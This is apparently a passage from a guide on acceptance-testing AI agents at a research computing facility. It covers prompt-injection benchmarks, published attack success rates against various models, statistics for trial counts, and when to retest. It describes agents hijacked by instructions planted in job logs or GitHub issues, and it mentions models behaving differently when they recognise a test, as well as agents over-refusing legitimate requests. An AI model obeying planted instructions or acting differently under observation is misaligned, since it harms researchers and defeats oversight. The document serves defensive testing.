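A facility could pass every test of forbidden requests by refusing everything. ASCEND's job checker, for example, refused some legitimate requests, a problem that a test consisting only of attacks would have missed. The acceptance procedure should therefore include complete tasks like these:

- Read a failed run's log, correct the input file, compile the program and submit a short test.
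- Work for more than an hour, so that the agent has to renew its token.
- Submit a job that starts after the token has expired and uploads its results when it finishes.
- Give a sub-agent part of the budget and get back what it doesn't use.
- Follow good advice in a log, such as a solver's suggestion to use a smaller time step.

If ordinary tasks fail often, researchers will probably go back to running agents under their own accounts, where the grant's limits don't apply.

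The facility should admit agents only after every token, path, spending, sub-agent and revocation test passes. In tests with planted instructions, it can accept that the model will sometimes try to follow them, as long as the controls block the forbidden action every time.

### What USC tested

CARC, the University of Southern California's computing centre, says it tested its agent harness in two stages. In the first, a program sent hundreds of made-up tool calls to the script that checks each action, and confirmed that the script blocked, allowed or asked about each one as expected. The program never executed the commands, so staff could safely test one that deletes another group's data. A test like this also takes little enough effort to repeat after every change to the rules.

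It can't show what an agent will propose, or what the agent will do after the script blocks a command. To find out, CARC ran agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster during a maintenance window, then adjusted the rules based on the results.

CARC published the approximate number of tests and examples of actions that the script blocks, allows or asks about. Its guide doesn't list the scenarios, name the model versions or give the number of scenarios that went wrong at first. Staff changed the rules to handle those scenarios, so passing them afterwards is weaker evidence of how the rules will handle new situations than passing sixty fresh ones would be. Another facility could set aside a third of its scenarios and run them only after the rules are final.

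### Measuring the task and the attack together

Many current tests of planted instructions follow *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work in simulated settings for office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's, and NIST counts the hijacking as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

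*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo scores agents by running fixed checks on the simulated environment after the run, for example to see whether an email went out or money moved, rather than relying on the agent's own account. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can do it. An agent that can't transfer money when its user asks will seem to resist every attack that involves a transfer.

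For the chemist's agent, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Agent ignores the planted instruction | Agent follows the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **It repairs the simulation** | The result the facility wants | A hijacking that the chemist may not notice |
| **It doesn't repair the simulation** | Possibly secure, but of no use | A hijacking that the failed task may reveal |

The attack success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent completed the user's task when an attack failed. In a preliminary test for *AutoDojo* (2026), agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of AgentDojo's office cases, because the documents were too long for them. Judged by that rate alone, all of those cases would have counted as successful defences.

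*Render Before Reading* (2026) found a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the default instructions, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The experiments then used instructions telling the agent that it had enough information to act. A facility should likewise report how many repairs the agent completes with a clean log and with a poisoned one, and how often the attack works.

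### TaskBound and other tests for research computing

Jie Li is developing TaskBound, a benchmark meant to test whether an agent will misuse a scheduler, which a banking simulation can't show. According to *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, it will measure task completion and attack success together, as AgentDojo does, but replace AgentDojo's office applications with Slurm actions and project folders. Each scenario will have a user task, an explicit policy for that task, and a fixed check of whether the agent broke the policy.

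Some planned scenarios involve silent changes to scientific parameters, data filters or records of where results came from. A check could, for example, compare the simulation temperature set in a repaired input file with the one in the original file.

Li described TaskBound as a plan in July 2026 and doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. A related benchmark, MSKazemi's *AOBench*, already tests agents on tasks such as scheduling jobs and enforcing policies, using a fixed snapshot with mock versions of Slurm and role-based permissions. It aims to measure whether agents do operational work with the right tools and permissions, so in an acceptance procedure it would suit the ordinary tasks better than the planted instructions.

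### Rates for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports one benchmark of planted instructions in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

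Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning turned on. The probes in the last column are a separate safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

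| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same scenarios it used for the test, and a real attacker would rarely get 200 attempts at a known target. The rates are therefore much higher than a facility should expect from ordinary planted text. Even so, a low rate against one attacker is a poor guide to the rate against another, since Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less robust against the stronger one.

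The results for Fable 5.1 also depend on which model answered. Its safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade happened when Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A facility that records only the model the user selected could attribute a failure to the wrong model.

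Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test of planted instructions. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that resists planted instructions may still help a user break the facility's rules.

Results for other agents are less encouraging. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into the chat much better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content, as a poisoned job log would. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) summarises an independent test by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who hid malicious instructions in GitHub issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a software project)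 and ran 4,176 experiments on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. They found that 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every guardrail.

The results range from 0.1% to more than 90% because the tests use different attacks, tasks and definitions of success. A facility cannot use any of them to predict how often its own agents will be misled by a poisoned log. Together they are a good reason to assume that some agents will be, and to rely on controls that work when the model fails.

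### How many trials are enough

Suppose a facility wants to claim that its agent follows planted instructions less than 1% of the time. The calculation behind the 95% bound on AEGIS's false alarms also shows how many clean runs this takes. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass has to be 5% or less:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The facility therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. Other targets need very different numbers:

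| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even if all of USC's sixty or so scenarios had passed without adjustment, they would have supported only a claim that the true failure rate was below about 5%. A single failure considerably increases the number of runs needed to support a given claim. To claim a rate below 1% with one failure, the facility would need 473 runs. It should decide on the number before it starts, because continuing until the result looks good makes the claim weaker than it appears.

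If each run takes ten minutes, 299 runs take about 50 hours, or five hours with ten agents at once. Making the runs independent is harder, because it requires many different poisoned logs. In the Shade results, the earlier attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have produced at least one success in each, but nine of the 40 scenarios had none. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so the number of different scenarios matters more than the total number of attempts.

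In Anthropic's browser tests, Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on withstood ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Counting these as 1,100 attempts would support a failure rate below 0.3%, but it is safer to count them as 110 scenarios, which supports only a rate below about 2.7%.

### When to test again

The calculation is valid only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. But an adaptive attacker studies what failed and tries something else, as Shade did. A facility should therefore ask someone who didn't build the controls to spend a few days trying to defeat them, changing tactics after each failure. The facility can then keep the successful attempts as permanent tests.

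Updates also weaken the claim, because the agent that passed may no longer be the one researchers use. Anthropic says it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after publishing the system card for Fable 5.1. Settings can change too. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' extended reasoning because the default had changed. Test records should include the client and model versions, the settings and the model that actually answered.

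A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions this awareness among the limits of its alignment tests, and notes that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Realistic logs and file names reduce this problem, so `/test-cohort` would be a poor choice of name for tests that involve a model.

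Not every change requires the full procedure:

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The login service, facility API or Slurm settings | All the control tests and the ordinary tasks |
| The agent's client, rules file or container | The path tests, manufactured tool calls, planted instructions and ordinary tasks |
| The model or its provider's safeguards | Planted instructions and ordinary tasks |
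| Someone reports a new kind of attack or a real incident | A new test based on it, with every model the facility supports |
| Nothing that staff know of | The control tests every week, and the full procedure every three months |

The weekly tests don't need a language model, so they can run automatically. They are also the only tests that cover every agent on the cluster, because researchers can install a new model long before staff have tested it.
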